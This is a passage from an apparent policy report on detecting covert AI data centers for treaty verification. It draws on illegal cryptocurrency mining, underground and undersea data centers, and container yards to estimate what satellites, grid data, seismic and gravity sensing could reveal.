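Most of the detailed public work concerns American data centers, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a large one in Inner Mongolia, where the familiar clues also worked. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power at 170 MW and its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Only two of its three zones have enough cooling for AI computing. Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so coloured smears on the cooling-tower fans showed that they were turning. Cars outside one building and water vapour above the towers also suggested that the site was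 running. A sharp daylight photograph can therefore sometimes show that cooling equipment is on, but a single image cannot show how hard it is working.

Horinger is a weak test of search because an official ceremony marked the start of construction, the local government announced later progress, and the site is 17 times the supposed 10 MW limit. But it shows why a verifier should state that limit in megawatts rather than H100-equivalents. Its Huawei chips are less efficient than Nvidia's newest, so it has only about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A 10 MW site with the same chips would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, half the number in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate.

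Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than any public test suggests. They have more and sharper images, as well as secret records of places that other governments have tried to hide, which could serve as training examples. The US military has used automated object detection since 2017, when it launched Project Maven to find objects of interest in more drone video than its analysts could watch. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from an American policy organisation, calls Maven the most significant American effort of its kind, but criticises the intelligence community for never building its analysts' expertise into models and shared data systems to the same degree. It is also easier to train a system to find vehicles in video than to find covert AI data centers, because an agency can collect thousands of examples of vehicles but may have no confirmed example of a covert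 AI data center.

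## Cases of illegal cryptocurrency mining found and missed by grid operators

Police and power companies have found thousands of illegal cryptocurrency mines. The people who run them hide computers from authorities that want to shut them down, so these mines are the closest thing to a natural experiment in concealing a data center.

Most of the known cases involve Bitcoin. Specialised machines guess answers to a numerical puzzle trillions of times a second, and whoever finds an answer first earns new coins. Miners measure their guessing speed, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Multiplying hashrate by the energy used per guess gives the machines' power draw. The conversions below assume 60 joules per trillion guesses in 2021 and 25 in 2026, and they could be off by about a third.

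### China after the ban

China had more Bitcoin mining than any other country until its government banned it in June 2021. Global hashrate fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), and recovered to 193.64 EH/s by late December as miners moved their machines abroad. China's share was already falling sharply before the ban, according to Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (2021).

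In the Cambridge data, China's hashrate was practically zero in July and August 2021. In September it was 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29 percent of the world total, and in January 2022 its share was still 21.11 percent. Running 30 EH/s at the time took about 1.8 GW, as much power as fourteen covert sites of 130 MW each.

The Cambridge centre based these figures on data from mining pools, and nobody visited or counted the mines in China. Miners usually join pools, which combine their guesses and share out the coins, and a pool's operator can see the internet address of each miner that connects. According to the centre's methodology, three or four pools added up their members' hashrate by country and sent in only the totals. The centre then assumed that miners outside these pools had the same geographical distribution. The participating pools had between 32 and 38 percent of global hashrate, and most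 had once been headquartered in China.

A miner can defeat this method by using a virtual private network or another proxy service to make the connection appear to come from somewhere else. The same data placed 3.06 percent of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97 percent in Ireland, although the centre knew of no meaningful mining in either country. The centre also distrusted one pool's figure for Zhejiang province in China and divided that hashrate among other provinces.

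The centre doubts that anyone could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many Chinese miners never stopped mining and used foreign proxies over the summer to hide where they were. Once the danger seemed to have passed, they went back to local proxies, which are faster and therefore slightly more profitable.

That is probably most of the explanation, but the low point in June suggests that some machines did stop. American miners averaged about 26 EH/s that month. If another 30 EH/s had been running in China on 27 June, almost no hashrate would have been left for the rest of the world, yet Russia and Canada had 25 EH/s between them in August. Daily estimates of hashrate are noisy, so this is only a rough check.

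Later estimates use more than internet addresses. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, combines data on mining pools, the trade in mining machines and the adoption of mining firmware (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). It estimated that China had 14.05 percent of the world's Bitcoin hashrate in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s (TheEnergyMag, *Miner Weekly*, 2025). The data company CryptoQuant put the share at 15 to 20 percent, according to a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025).

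Sales by the mining-machine maker Canaan, reported in the same story, are better corroboration. China provided 2.8 percent of Canaan's revenue in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. Miners can't fake those sales by using a proxy service, although some of the machines may have left China afterwards.

Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimated that China's hashrate had fallen to about 115 EH/s by June 2026. That is still nearly 3 GW of banned computing. Philpot attributes the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, an energy-rich region in the far west. But the price of bitcoin had also halved since October 2025, and miners in many countries were switching off old machines. China's hashrate fell by about 21 percent from its late 2025 level while the world's fell by 9 percent, so either enforcement had some effect or Chinese miners had older machines than most.

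The Chinese authorities may not have tried to find the 3 GW of computing. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the region has much more electricity than it can send elsewhere, and a source at a machine maker said that some local governments had built too many data centers. Officials with spare power to sell have little reason to look for the miners buying it. TheEnergyMag mentions unconfirmed rumours, from anonymous social media accounts, that police had seized hundreds of thousands of machines in Xinjiang. At 3 kilowatts each, even 200,000 machines would draw 600 MW. If the rumours are true, the authorities could find very large mines once they chose to look.

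### Malaysia's small mines

The evidence about individual sites is much better from Malaysia. Mining is legal there if the operator pays for electricity and taxes, so the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), searches mainly for theft. It found 13,827 premises stealing electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025, with losses of 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion), according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025). At 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, roughly what Malaysian businesses pay, those losses equal about 10 TWh of electricity, or an average of 200 MW over the period. Together, the premises drew only about one and a half times as much power as a single 130 MW site.

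The individual mines are tiny. Officials who raided two houses in May 2026 estimated the electricity theft at 34,000 ringgit a month, according to a news report on TNB's website. That implies about 50 kW per house, enough for around 15 mining machines or 50 H100-equivalents. Police elsewhere have found much larger mines. TheEnergyMag lists a raid in St. Petersburg where Russian police seized more than 2,700 machines, which would draw about 8 MW.

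Koopmanschap and Barten expect electricity records to be useless for finding a site with 100 H100-equivalents, twice the size of the mines in these houses. TNB had an advantage in finding the mines because the miners were stealing electricity. A utility can compare the electricity that a neighbourhood transformer delivers with the total on its customers' meters. If the transformer delivers an average of 400 kW and the meters account for 340 kW, ordinary losses might explain 10 or 20 kW of the gap, and someone nearby is probably stealing the rest. There is no such gap if a mine's operators pay for all their electricity. Theft can also overload equipment. A deputy minister warned that it could break the utility's facilities, and a failed transformer would bring engineers to the mine's street.

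TNB has since turned to smart meters and a database of suspects, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes the last stage of the search, in which drones with heat sensors fly over rows of shops and abandoned houses and police carry handheld devices that detect irregular power use. Some miners install heat shields or move from one empty building to another. Others play recordings of nature sounds to cover the machines' noise, and neighbours have complained to the authorities about strange bird sounds.

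The drones can detect illegal mining more easily than a satellite can detect a data center on an industrial estate, because they fly low over a small area and an abandoned house is not normally warm. A heat shield may hide the machines from above, but it doesn't hide the missing electricity.

The number of mines TNB missed is much harder to determine. In the state of Melaka, the utility recorded 30 cases and losses of 10.46 million ringgit in 2024, then 85 cases and 29.63 million in 2025, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026). A state official took the increase as a sign that mining was growing, but a more thorough search would also have found more cases. The average loss was about 349,000 ringgit in both years, which suggests that TNB may apply a standard estimate to each case. If so, the losses are a poor measure of how large the mines were.

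Estimates of total mining and of theft are also too rough to subtract one from the other and find how much theft remains undiscovered. Philpot puts all Malaysian mining, legal and illegal, at about 6 EH/s, which would take 150 MW. But according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026), a deputy minister estimated the thefts alone at 700 million ringgit a year, which at the same price is nearly 180 MW.

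Bitcoin miners set up a large mine in ElementX Mall, a nearly empty shopping complex beside the Strait of Malacca, in early 2022. The machines were gone by early 2025, but only after a video of them had spread on TikTok. The Star does not accuse the miners of stealing electricity. If they were paying for it, TNB may have known about the load all along and had no reason to object.

### Power shortages in Kazakhstan and Iran

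Kazakhstan's problem was the total load from mining rather than individual mines. Many miners moved there from China, and the country's hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. That would have required about 1.6 GW, roughly an eighth of Kazakhstan's average electricity demand. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reported that repeated power cuts followed late that year, and that the government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones.

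A grid operator can tell from a shortage on that scale that demand has grown, but not which buildings are responsible. The Cambridge figure also combines registered and unregistered mines, so it doesn't show how many illegal ones went undetected. According to Philpot, Kazakhstan's hashrate had fallen to about 15 EH/s by June 2026, after years of government electricity rationing and crackdowns on illegal operators. Low bitcoin prices also contributed.

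Iran's figures are harder to trust. In the Cambridge data, Iran's hashrate dropped from 3.75 EH/s in August 2021 to 0.23 EH/s in January 2022, which would mean that all mining in the country was running on about 14 MW. Either nearly all the miners had stopped that winter or many had hidden their location. International sanctions gave them a reason to hide their location from foreign pools as well as from their own government.

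The later drop has a clearer cause. Philpot estimates that Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to about 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in late February 2026. The strikes hit energy infrastructure, and the grid began emergency power cuts. Outsiders could therefore tell that roughly 175 MW of computing had gone offline in a closed country, but not which sites had lost power.

### Counting mines that nobody was hiding

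The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) had an easier job, since most American mines are legal businesses. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes how its staff identified 137 mines from trade publications, company accounts, news reports, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. They found the maximum power of 101 mines, which totaled 10,275 MW, but had both a location and a capacity for only 52. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the 10,275 MW to all 137 mines, which would make the average 75 MW. The total covers only 101 mines, so the average is about 102 MW.

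The staff also had to guess how hard the machines were running. They assumed 80 percent of capacity, based on information from a few mines, which gave about 70 TWh a year. A second estimate assigned the United States 38 percent of the Cambridge range for worldwide Bitcoin mining, a share that was already two years old. This gave 25 to 91 TWh a year. The first estimate falls within this range, but the difference between the ends of the range is enough to run 58 sites of 130 MW.

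The EIA planned a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use from February to July 2024, but soon discontinued it after mining companies sued. In a settlement, the agency agreed to destroy the data it had collected, according to Blockchaining's *The Federal Government Still Does Not Know How Much Electricity Crypto Mining*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better counting of mines as an option for the federal government.

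The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) could not establish the size of a quarter of the cryptocurrency mines it knew about, even though many US mining companies report to investors. This shows the limits of public records more than those of intelligence services. The EIA does not mention satellite images or utilities' customer records among its sources, and a verifier with access to either would probably have done better.

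### How far the comparison carries

Illegal miners can hide large amounts of computing by splitting it up. Each machine works independently and needs only an ordinary internet connection, so 200 MW can be spread over thousands of houses and shops. A training cluster is much harder to split because it relies on short network links. Even if a state divided its chips into clusters of 5,000, as Scher and Thiergart suggest it might, each cluster would draw about 6 MW, as much as 120 of the Malaysian houses.

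Miners can also switch off at short notice. In Texas, mines are major participants in a program that enlisted up to 1,530 MW of large users to cut their demand at peak times. Ethan Vera, an executive at Luxor, told Philpot that the AI capacity replacing some mines can't yet do this. A miner who hears that inspectors are coming can shut down and lose a few hours' income. A state that kept interrupting a training run would delay the whole project, so its cluster would be there, and probably running, whenever a verifier looked.

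These differences make a state's site easier to find, but the state has a much greater advantage in its control of the utility. TNB could read the meters, inspect the transformers and fly drones over any street, but a foreign verifier can do none of this without permission or spies. The state could give its data center a proper grid connection and an account under another name, so that no electricity would be missing and no transformer overloaded. It could also afford a building with adequate cooling and guards, which few people hiding machines in an empty shop can. Malaysia's thousands of discoveries are therefore good evidence of what a government can find on its own territory but very weak evidence of what another government could find there. The mall where mining continued for three years may be a closer parallel to a state's hidden data center.

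Venezuela bans private mining and reaffirmed the ban in May 2026, but a researcher quoted by Philpot says that state operations account for the overwhelming majority of the country's hashrate. The state operations take power where it is generated, at points where the national grid cannot use it. Venezuelan hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026, and outside analysts could not tell whether the state had installed new machines or found more power for the old ones.

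Even that limited knowledge was available only because miners must submit their guesses to the Bitcoin network to earn anything. A covert AI data center does not need to send its results to anyone abroad. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have a facility power close to Venezuela's total of about 150 MW, but it would produce no hashrate to reveal its existence.

A verifier could still look at the power plants. The EIA tracked five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where miners had set up. Their combined output was low before the miners came, then rose sharply from 2021, and the plants used a growing share of it on site. The EIA could track this because American plants report their output and it already knew which plants to check from news stories and company reports. A verifier without those reports could list a country's underused plants, watch for increases in output,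 and check whether the extra electricity reaches ordinary customers.

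## Existing underground data centers and the detection of tunnelling

A state can hide computers more thoroughly than any illegal cryptocurrency miner by putting them inside a mountain, where satellites can't photograph them. Companies already run data centers in tunnels, old mines and bunkers. They do so for physical security and lower temperatures, according to the trade publication DCD. None of the sites described below was built in secret.

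### Data centers in tunnels and mines

The Chinese internet company Tencent dug its Qixing data center into a hill about 100 metres high in Gui'an, in Guizhou province, between September 2017 and July 2020. The tunnels have more than 30,000 square metres of floor and five cave-like entrances, according to the South China Morning Post. They have room for 50,000 servers, which Tencent uses for disaster recovery. China Daily's *Gui'an's Tencent Qixing Data Center wins National Quality Engineering Award* (2024) calls the site the most highly protected in China. At 400 watts each, 50,000 servers would draw about 20 MW. Air moving at 10 metres a second would need about 110 square metres of outlets to carry that heat away. Zhang's *Small and Close or Big and Far Away* describes the five tunnels as 15 metres high, so they could easily provide that area.

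Vegetation on the hill may make the data center look no different from natural caves from a distance, as Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports, but the tunnels hold only a sixth of the 300,000 servers planned for the roughly 47-hectare site. The other 250,000 need space outside the tunnels.

The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, on the west coast of Norway, occupies a former olivine mine. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* describes six levels with 75 chambers, 120,000 square metres of potential floor space and a spiral access road 1,300 metres long. The chambers could hold 200 MW of IT equipment, according to Computer Weekly. Baxtel reports that in 2026 the site had 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW under construction, and that most of the caverns were still unused.

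Its cooling system pumps in fjord water at 8 °C and passes it through heat exchangers, according to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*. Business Norway credits the site with zero water use in the sense that it consumes no water, but the seawater still carries heat out of the mountain.

Datacenter Forum reports that Lefdal's operator also put the transformers for its 80 MW supply in separate halls deep inside the mountain, to keep out people and drones. An analyst would therefore miss the substation in satellite photographs, where it is one of the best clues to an ordinary data center. But the supply still comes from the regional 132-kilovolt network, and the site needs an entrance, a road and seawater pipes.

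A DLA Piper article (2026) on civilian uses for military sites describes a data center with six halls inside a mountain, cooled by water from 100 metres down in a fjord. In Helsinki, a data center cut into bedrock heats thousands of homes, according to Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025). The data center probably produces at least several megawatts of waste heat, which leaves the rock through the city's heating pipes.

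### How much rock a new site would produce

The amount of digging depends on how tightly the builder packs the computers. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square metres for a 10 MW site works out to 200 square metres per megawatt, while Lefdal's 120,000 square metres for 200 MW works out to 600. The table assumes halls 8 metres high, plus 50% more digging for access tunnels, shafts and equipment rooms. It also assumes that rock weighs about 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre and that each truck carries 25 tonnes.

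| IT power and layout | Floor area | Hall volume | Rock removed | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW, tightly packed | 2,000 m² | 16,000 m³ | 24,000 m³ | 2,600 |
| 10 MW, spaced as at Lefdal | 6,000 m² | 48,000 m³ | 72,000 m³ | 7,800 |
| 100 MW, tightly packed | 20,000 m² | 160,000 m³ | 240,000 m³ | 26,000 |
| 100 MW, spaced as at Lefdal | 60,000 m² | 480,000 m³ | 720,000 m³ | 78,000 |

These figures could be too low. If Tencent's 30,000 square metres are on one level and the tunnels are 15 metres high throughout, their volume is about 450,000 cubic metres for perhaps 20 MW. AI servers use much more power in the same space than ordinary servers, so a covert AI site should need less room per megawatt. However, a builder also has to leave enough rock between the halls to hold up the roof.

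In a small project, digging the access route can produce most of the excavated rock. Lefdal's spiral road is 14 metres wide and 8.5 metres high, and cutting it removed about 155,000 cubic metres of rock, more than six times the total for the tightly packed 10 MW site. A short, level tunnel into a hillside would produce much less rock, but the builder would need a suitable hill.

Over two years of 300 working days each, the tightly packed 100 MW site would send out about 43 trucks a day, or one every 11 minutes in an eight-hour shift. The 10 MW site would send out four or five a day. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock. Piled 5 metres deep, the spoil from the larger site would cover 7.2 hectares, or about 720 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. Spoil from the smaller site would cover about 72 pixels, which is still visible but easy to mistake for a builder's yard.

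A quarry could hide the spoil among the stone it sells. For a quarry that sells a million tonnes a year, the 65,000 tonnes from the 10 MW site would be a small share of sales, but the 650,000 tonnes from the 100 MW site would make up about a third of sales over the two years. The verifier could estimate the quarry's volume from satellite photographs taken at different angles and check whether the quarry had grown enough to account for the stone leaving it.

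### Reusing a mine or bunker

Using an existing mine avoids most of this evidence because the halls were dug years earlier. It can also be cheaper. Lefdal's operator told Capacity Media that construction in the mine costs 40 to 50 percent as much as it would above ground. But some mines are wet or unstable. TechRadar's *Russia considers turning exhausted coal mines into data centers* warns of groundwater, weakened rock, and difficulty providing ventilation and emergency access.

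Using an existing mine also helps the verifier, because a country has a limited number of large mines and most appear in geological surveys, company accounts or old maps. The verifier could list the mines with enough space and watch the supposedly closed ones for new power lines, resurfaced roads or pumped water. A working mine is harder to judge because it already has trucks, fans and a large electricity supply. The verifier would have to compare its electricity use with its ore output, much as it would at a smelter.

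Bunkers are usually smaller, but a 10 MW site doesn't need much floor space. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, mentions an American bunker of 54,000 square feet, or about 5,000 square metres. It would fit about 8 MW at Lefdal's spacing and 25 MW if tightly packed. Its original power supply and ventilation would almost certainly be too small, so the builder would have to add cables and large air or water outlets to a site that had operated without them for decades. An old bunker may also be on a rival's list of military targets, in which case someone is probably already collecting images of it.

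### Detecting the excavation

Of these methods, only satellite photography works well for a search, and it detects the surface works rather than the underground hall. Analysts look for spoil heaps, tunnel entrances, new roads and ventilation shafts. The Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area* used such images to identify unusual tunnels in Inner Mongolia, possibly built to conceal missile launchers or their loading. Covering an excavation does not necessarily hide the work. The Federation's *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* reported that in 2021 commercial images still showed construction progressing at three sites in northern China where shelters stood over suspected missile silos. China had neither confirmed nor denied that they were silos.

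Both cases involved military sites with distinctive layouts. A tunnel for computers could look like one for a road, a hydroelectric plant or a grain store, so an analyst might correctly report a tunnel but not know what it was for.

Other methods measure how digging affects the ground. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the range of these methods, so the ranges here are rough calculations from ordinary physics and engineering.

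Radar satellites can measure ground movements of a few millimetres by comparing echoes from repeated passes. In soft ground, a tunnel 10 metres wide and 20 metres down might lower the surface by about 30 millimetres, which is easy to measure. The walls of a hall 100 metres down in hard rock would move inward by about a millimetre, and the surface would sink by perhaps a tenth of that, too little for the satellite to detect. The radar might still detect the growing spoil heap, or sinking over a wider area if the builder pumped out a lot of groundwater.

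Vibrations from blasting travel further. A blast that extends a large hall by 5 metres breaks about 600 cubic metres of rock, so the tightly packed sites would take about 40 blasts for 10 MW and 400 for 100 MW. Each blast would probably have a magnitude between 1 and 2, and a sensitive seismic station could record it from tens of kilometres away. Quarries and mines produce similar signals every working day, so the verifier would face the same kind of ambiguity as the test-ban negotiators in 1963. A pattern of blasts where no quarry exists would be much stronger evidence. A tunnel-boring machine would avoid the blasts, but few firms make large ones, and buying one would leave records.

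Gravity measurements can detect the missing mass of excavated rock. Gravity directly above the tightly packed 100 MW site, buried 100 metres down, would be about 260 microgals weaker (one microgal is roughly a billionth of normal gravity). For the 10 MW site, the difference would be about 40 microgals. A good portable instrument can detect a difference of about 10 microgals under favourable conditions, but the signal fades quickly with distance.

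| Method | Approximate reach for a hall 100 m down in hard rock | What could cause the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | From orbit, but only for works at the surface | Mines, road tunnels, depots |
| Radar measurement of ground movement | Probably too weak to detect the hall itself | Groundwater pumping, ordinary mining |
| Seismic sensing of blasts | Tens of kilometres | Quarries, road building |
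| Seismic sensing of fans and pumps | Probably hundreds of metres to a few kilometres | Mine ventilation, factories, waterworks |
| Gravity | About 300 m for 100 MW, 130 m for 10 MW | Caves, old workings, natural changes in the rock |

The short ranges support Koopmanschap and Barten's view that this kind of sensing can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. To survey an area the size of France for 100 MW halls, a team would have to measure gravity about every 500 metres, which comes to more than two million readings. At 40 readings a day, one team would need about 150 years. The team would also need the host's permission, or would have to trespass many times without being noticed. Finding 10 MW halls would require a much finer grid.

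Sensors are more useful once the verifier has a particular mountain to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think seismic monitoring is especially helpful for underground sites because it can detect compressors and fans that cameras can't see, but they add that the builder could defeat it by damping the vibrations. Even a clear signal may not identify a data center, since many fans and pumps in other facilities turn at similar speeds. Damping would not hide the heat the machines have to remove, so a verifier with sensors nearby should also look for warm air or water.

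### The military complex near Beijing

One very large construction site has already prompted speculation about a hidden AI data center. *China builds huge wartime military command centre in Beijing*, a Financial Times article of 30 January 2025, made the site widely known and described it as covering about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres), about 30 kilometres southwest of the capital. According to Global Construction Review, US intelligence believed the site would become a wartime command center, and a former official cited its size and "partially buried characteristics" as reasons to think it would replace an older command center in the Western Hills.

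The evidence for underground halls was more tentative than many headlines suggested. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that studies satellite imagery, saw "several possible underground facilities" and possible passages between them. He said assessing them fully would take more information, Taiwan News reports. Nobody had seen a military presence at the site, though signs prohibited drones and photography and guards refused to discuss the project. A shopkeeper told reporters it was a military area, according to Asia Times. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details.

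Later images show the site moving towards completion. Al Jazeera's *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين.. صور ترصد توسع مجمع قيادي صيني ضخم* (2026) compares images from January 2023 and May 2026, a period in which large concrete buildings replaced villages and farmland. Builders were adding roofs in early 2026, and by 1 April there were noticeably fewer cranes. Al Jazeera gives the area as 7.4 square kilometres, perhaps because it draws the boundary differently. According to Al Jazeera, Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, makes the firmer claim that images show deep excavations and tunnels, but the new images it describes show construction on the surface.

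Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could shelter AI computers. He argues that a command center would explain the guards and secrecy, that the site has plenty of room, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. He says he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that China would try to conceal such evidence, which is true but would apply equally to any other guarded site in the country.

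The strongest support for his case may be the scale of the digging, though he doesn't spell this out. If the builders dug 10 metres deep over a tenth of the 6 square kilometres, they removed about 6 million cubic metres of earth and rock. Tightly packed halls for 100 MW would add only 4 percent to that, so neither the spoil nor the trucks would reveal them. But American intelligence has been studying the site since at least early 2025, which makes it an odd place to hide a data center. A verifier could test whether the lake is used for cooling by looking for intakes, outfalls and, in winter, unfrozen patches. A command center also needs power and cooling, so the verifier would have to check whether the site uses far more of both than its visible buildings and likely staff would need.

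### What burial leaves outside

Burial hides the building and the rows of fans that analysts and classifiers rely on, but the site still needs power, cooling and a way in for people and spare parts. A 100 MW site needs a high-voltage supply or a power plant, and either hundreds of square metres of air outlets or a substantial flow of cooling water. Few closed mines or storage depots need that much power or cooling.

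At 10 MW, burial is more useful to a violator. The air outlets need only about 55 square metres in total, roughly the cross-section of a road tunnel, and the electricity supply could pass for that of a working mine. If the halls already exist, there may be no spoil heap. The verifier would then depend much more on the mine's accounts and on people who know what goes in and out.

Building a data center underground may also soon be less suspicious. After Ukrainian drones struck several Russian data centers in October 2026, Russia's digital ministry proposed putting important ones underground and camouflaging them from the air, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. TechRadar reports that the governor of Kemerovo, a coal region, suggested using exhausted open pits, some about 300 metres deep, and covering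 them with roofs and perhaps parks. Experts expect Russia to build five to ten underground sites of 5 to 10 MW each by 2031, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground*.

Those sites would be at or below the minimum size at which satellites are supposed to reliably find even unconcealed data centers. Their owners would also have a good military reason to hide them. A treaty could require states to declare underground data centers and admit inspectors, but a government that fears drone strikes may be reluctant to disclose their locations.

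## Existing containerized, floating and undersea data centers

A violator could also put the computers in mobile units, which may be gone by the time a verifier who has identified their location arrives. Companies already install servers in shipping containers, on barges and in steel capsules on the seabed. Nearly all of these units stay in one place once they start operating, because they need steady power and usually a cable to the local network.

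### Container yards

A 12-metre container holds about 100 H100-equivalents and uses about 100 kW. For 1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten cite prefabricated modules with air-cooled chillers from the equipment makers Vertiv and Schneider Electric. The table scales up both designs. It assumes 90 square metres of land per container, three times the container's own area, and facility power of 1.3 times IT power.

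| Equipment | 10 MW of IT power | 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Containers of 100 kW | 100 | 1,000 |
| Outdoor condensers, at two to six per container | 200–600 | 2,000–6,000 |
| Land for the containers | 0.9 hectares | 9 hectares |
| Or: modules of 1 MW | 10 | 100 |
| Chillers, at one or two per module | 10–20 | 100–200 |
| Transformers of 2.5 MW | 6 | 52 |
| Backup generators of 2.5 MW, for full backup | 6 | 52 |

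A single data center container behind a factory could pass for storage, but a hundred would be much harder to explain because each needs a heavy power cable and condensers that run day and night. Ordinary depots stack their containers, move them often and supply no power to most of them. Even a refrigerated container at a port uses only a few kilowatts. A yard of data center containers looks most like a cryptocurrency mine, since many miners also use rows of containers with fans. A state could claim that the yard was a mine, but it would be admitting that the site held computers, and an inspector could easily tell mining machines from AI servers.

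Fitting more computing into each container would reduce the number of containers but not the total heat. Subsea Cloud, an American company, advertises a 6-metre container that uses about 1 MW and cools its servers by immersing them in fluid. Ten of these containers would take up little space but would still need a substation and a way to shed about 10 MW of heat. Teague and colleagues found no independent confirmation that any of Subsea Cloud's undersea units is operating.

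Moving the containers is of limited help. If the operator of a 10 MW cluster moved it every month, and disconnecting, transporting and reconnecting its 100 containers took a week, the cluster would lose nearly a quarter of its working time. Each stop would also need a 13 MW power supply. Because the substations can't move, an operator who rotated among three yards would have three fixed sites to hide instead of one.

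### What companies have built at sea

Microsoft ran the first undersea trials under the name Project Natick. In 2015 it put a single rack of servers in a capsule off California for about four months. In 2018 it lowered a larger, 12.2-metre capsule to a depth of 36 metres off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. That capsule used 240 kW, roughly the power of two or three AI containers, and had no GPUs, the chips AI training relies on.

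BGR's *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* reports that six of Microsoft's 855 undersea servers failed, compared with eight of 135 on land. The failure rate was about eight times lower at sea, though with so few failures the exact ratio is uncertain. Microsoft had filled the capsule with dry nitrogen to prevent corrosion, and no technician could knock a cable loose. But the company confirmed in June 2024 that it had closed the project, Canakci (2026) reports in *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China*. Teague and colleagues say observers widely blamed the closure on the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware.

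The Chinese company HiCloud opened a commercial undersea site off Hainan in 2023. By February 2025 the site had two modules, each with about 400 servers, at a depth of about 35 metres. HiCloud has not disclosed which chips they use. Its long-term plan is for 100 modules that together perform 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. If that figure refers to the arithmetic used in AI, the whole site would have the computing power of only 1,000 to 2,000 H100s.

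HiCloud's newer site is about 10 kilometres off Shanghai, and China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) gives its planned capacity as 24 MW. The first phase has only 2.3 MW. *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) says it comprises one data module, two 35-kilovolt cables and a control center on land. The Indian Express' *How China built world's first wind-powered underwater data centre off Shanghai* reports that China Telecom has installed GPUs there. The module has 192 racks and averages 12 kW per rack, about enough for one server with eight H100s. Racks for Nvidia's newest AI systems draw more than 100 kW, so the site is still far below the power density of a modern training cluster.

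Planned floating data centers are much larger than the undersea sites. MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers* reports that a barge in Stockton, California, has operated as a data center for several years. But Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026) reported in December that no large floating data center was operating yet. The table compares the main floating projects with the undersea sites.

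| Project | Status | Power | Chips | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natick, Orkney | Ran from 2018 to 2020 | 0.24 MW | No GPUs | Grid on shore |
| Hainan | Operating | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Grid on shore |
| Shanghai | First phase operating since May 2026 | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned | GPUs of undisclosed type | Wind farm, with grid backup |
| Samsung Heavy Industries, Texas | Design nearly complete; no tenant signed | Two units of 50 MW | Not chosen | Local grid |
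| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics | Planned for 2027 | 20–73 MW | Not disclosed | A second ship |
| Seatrium, Singapore | Concept approved in principle | 30 MW | Not disclosed | Generators on the barge |

Most of these vessels would rarely move. Samsung would moor its units to a riverbank. Giella (2026), in *Texas may get world's largest floating data center*, gives 2028 as the expected opening date. According to Maruccia's *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*, Mitsui also plans to convert old ships with Hitachi, but these would stay in port and rely on connections to land. Kinetics is an exception because its vessels could compute while under way, according to Data Center Frontier's *Kinetics and Mitsui O.S.K. Lines Launch Innovative Floating Data Center Platform*, but that claim comes from the project's announcement rather than a test.

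### Training away from land

Power is the hardest thing to supply on a ship. A converted car carrier could offer 54,000 square metres of floor, enough for 90 MW of IT equipment at the spacing used in the Lefdal mine. But a cargo ship's generators usually produce only a few megawatts, and its much larger main engine turns the propeller, so the Kinetics project needs a second vessel for power. Kinetics' parent company, Karpowership, has more than 8,000 MW of generators on 45 ships, an average of nearly 180 MW each, so floating power plants of the necessary size already exist.

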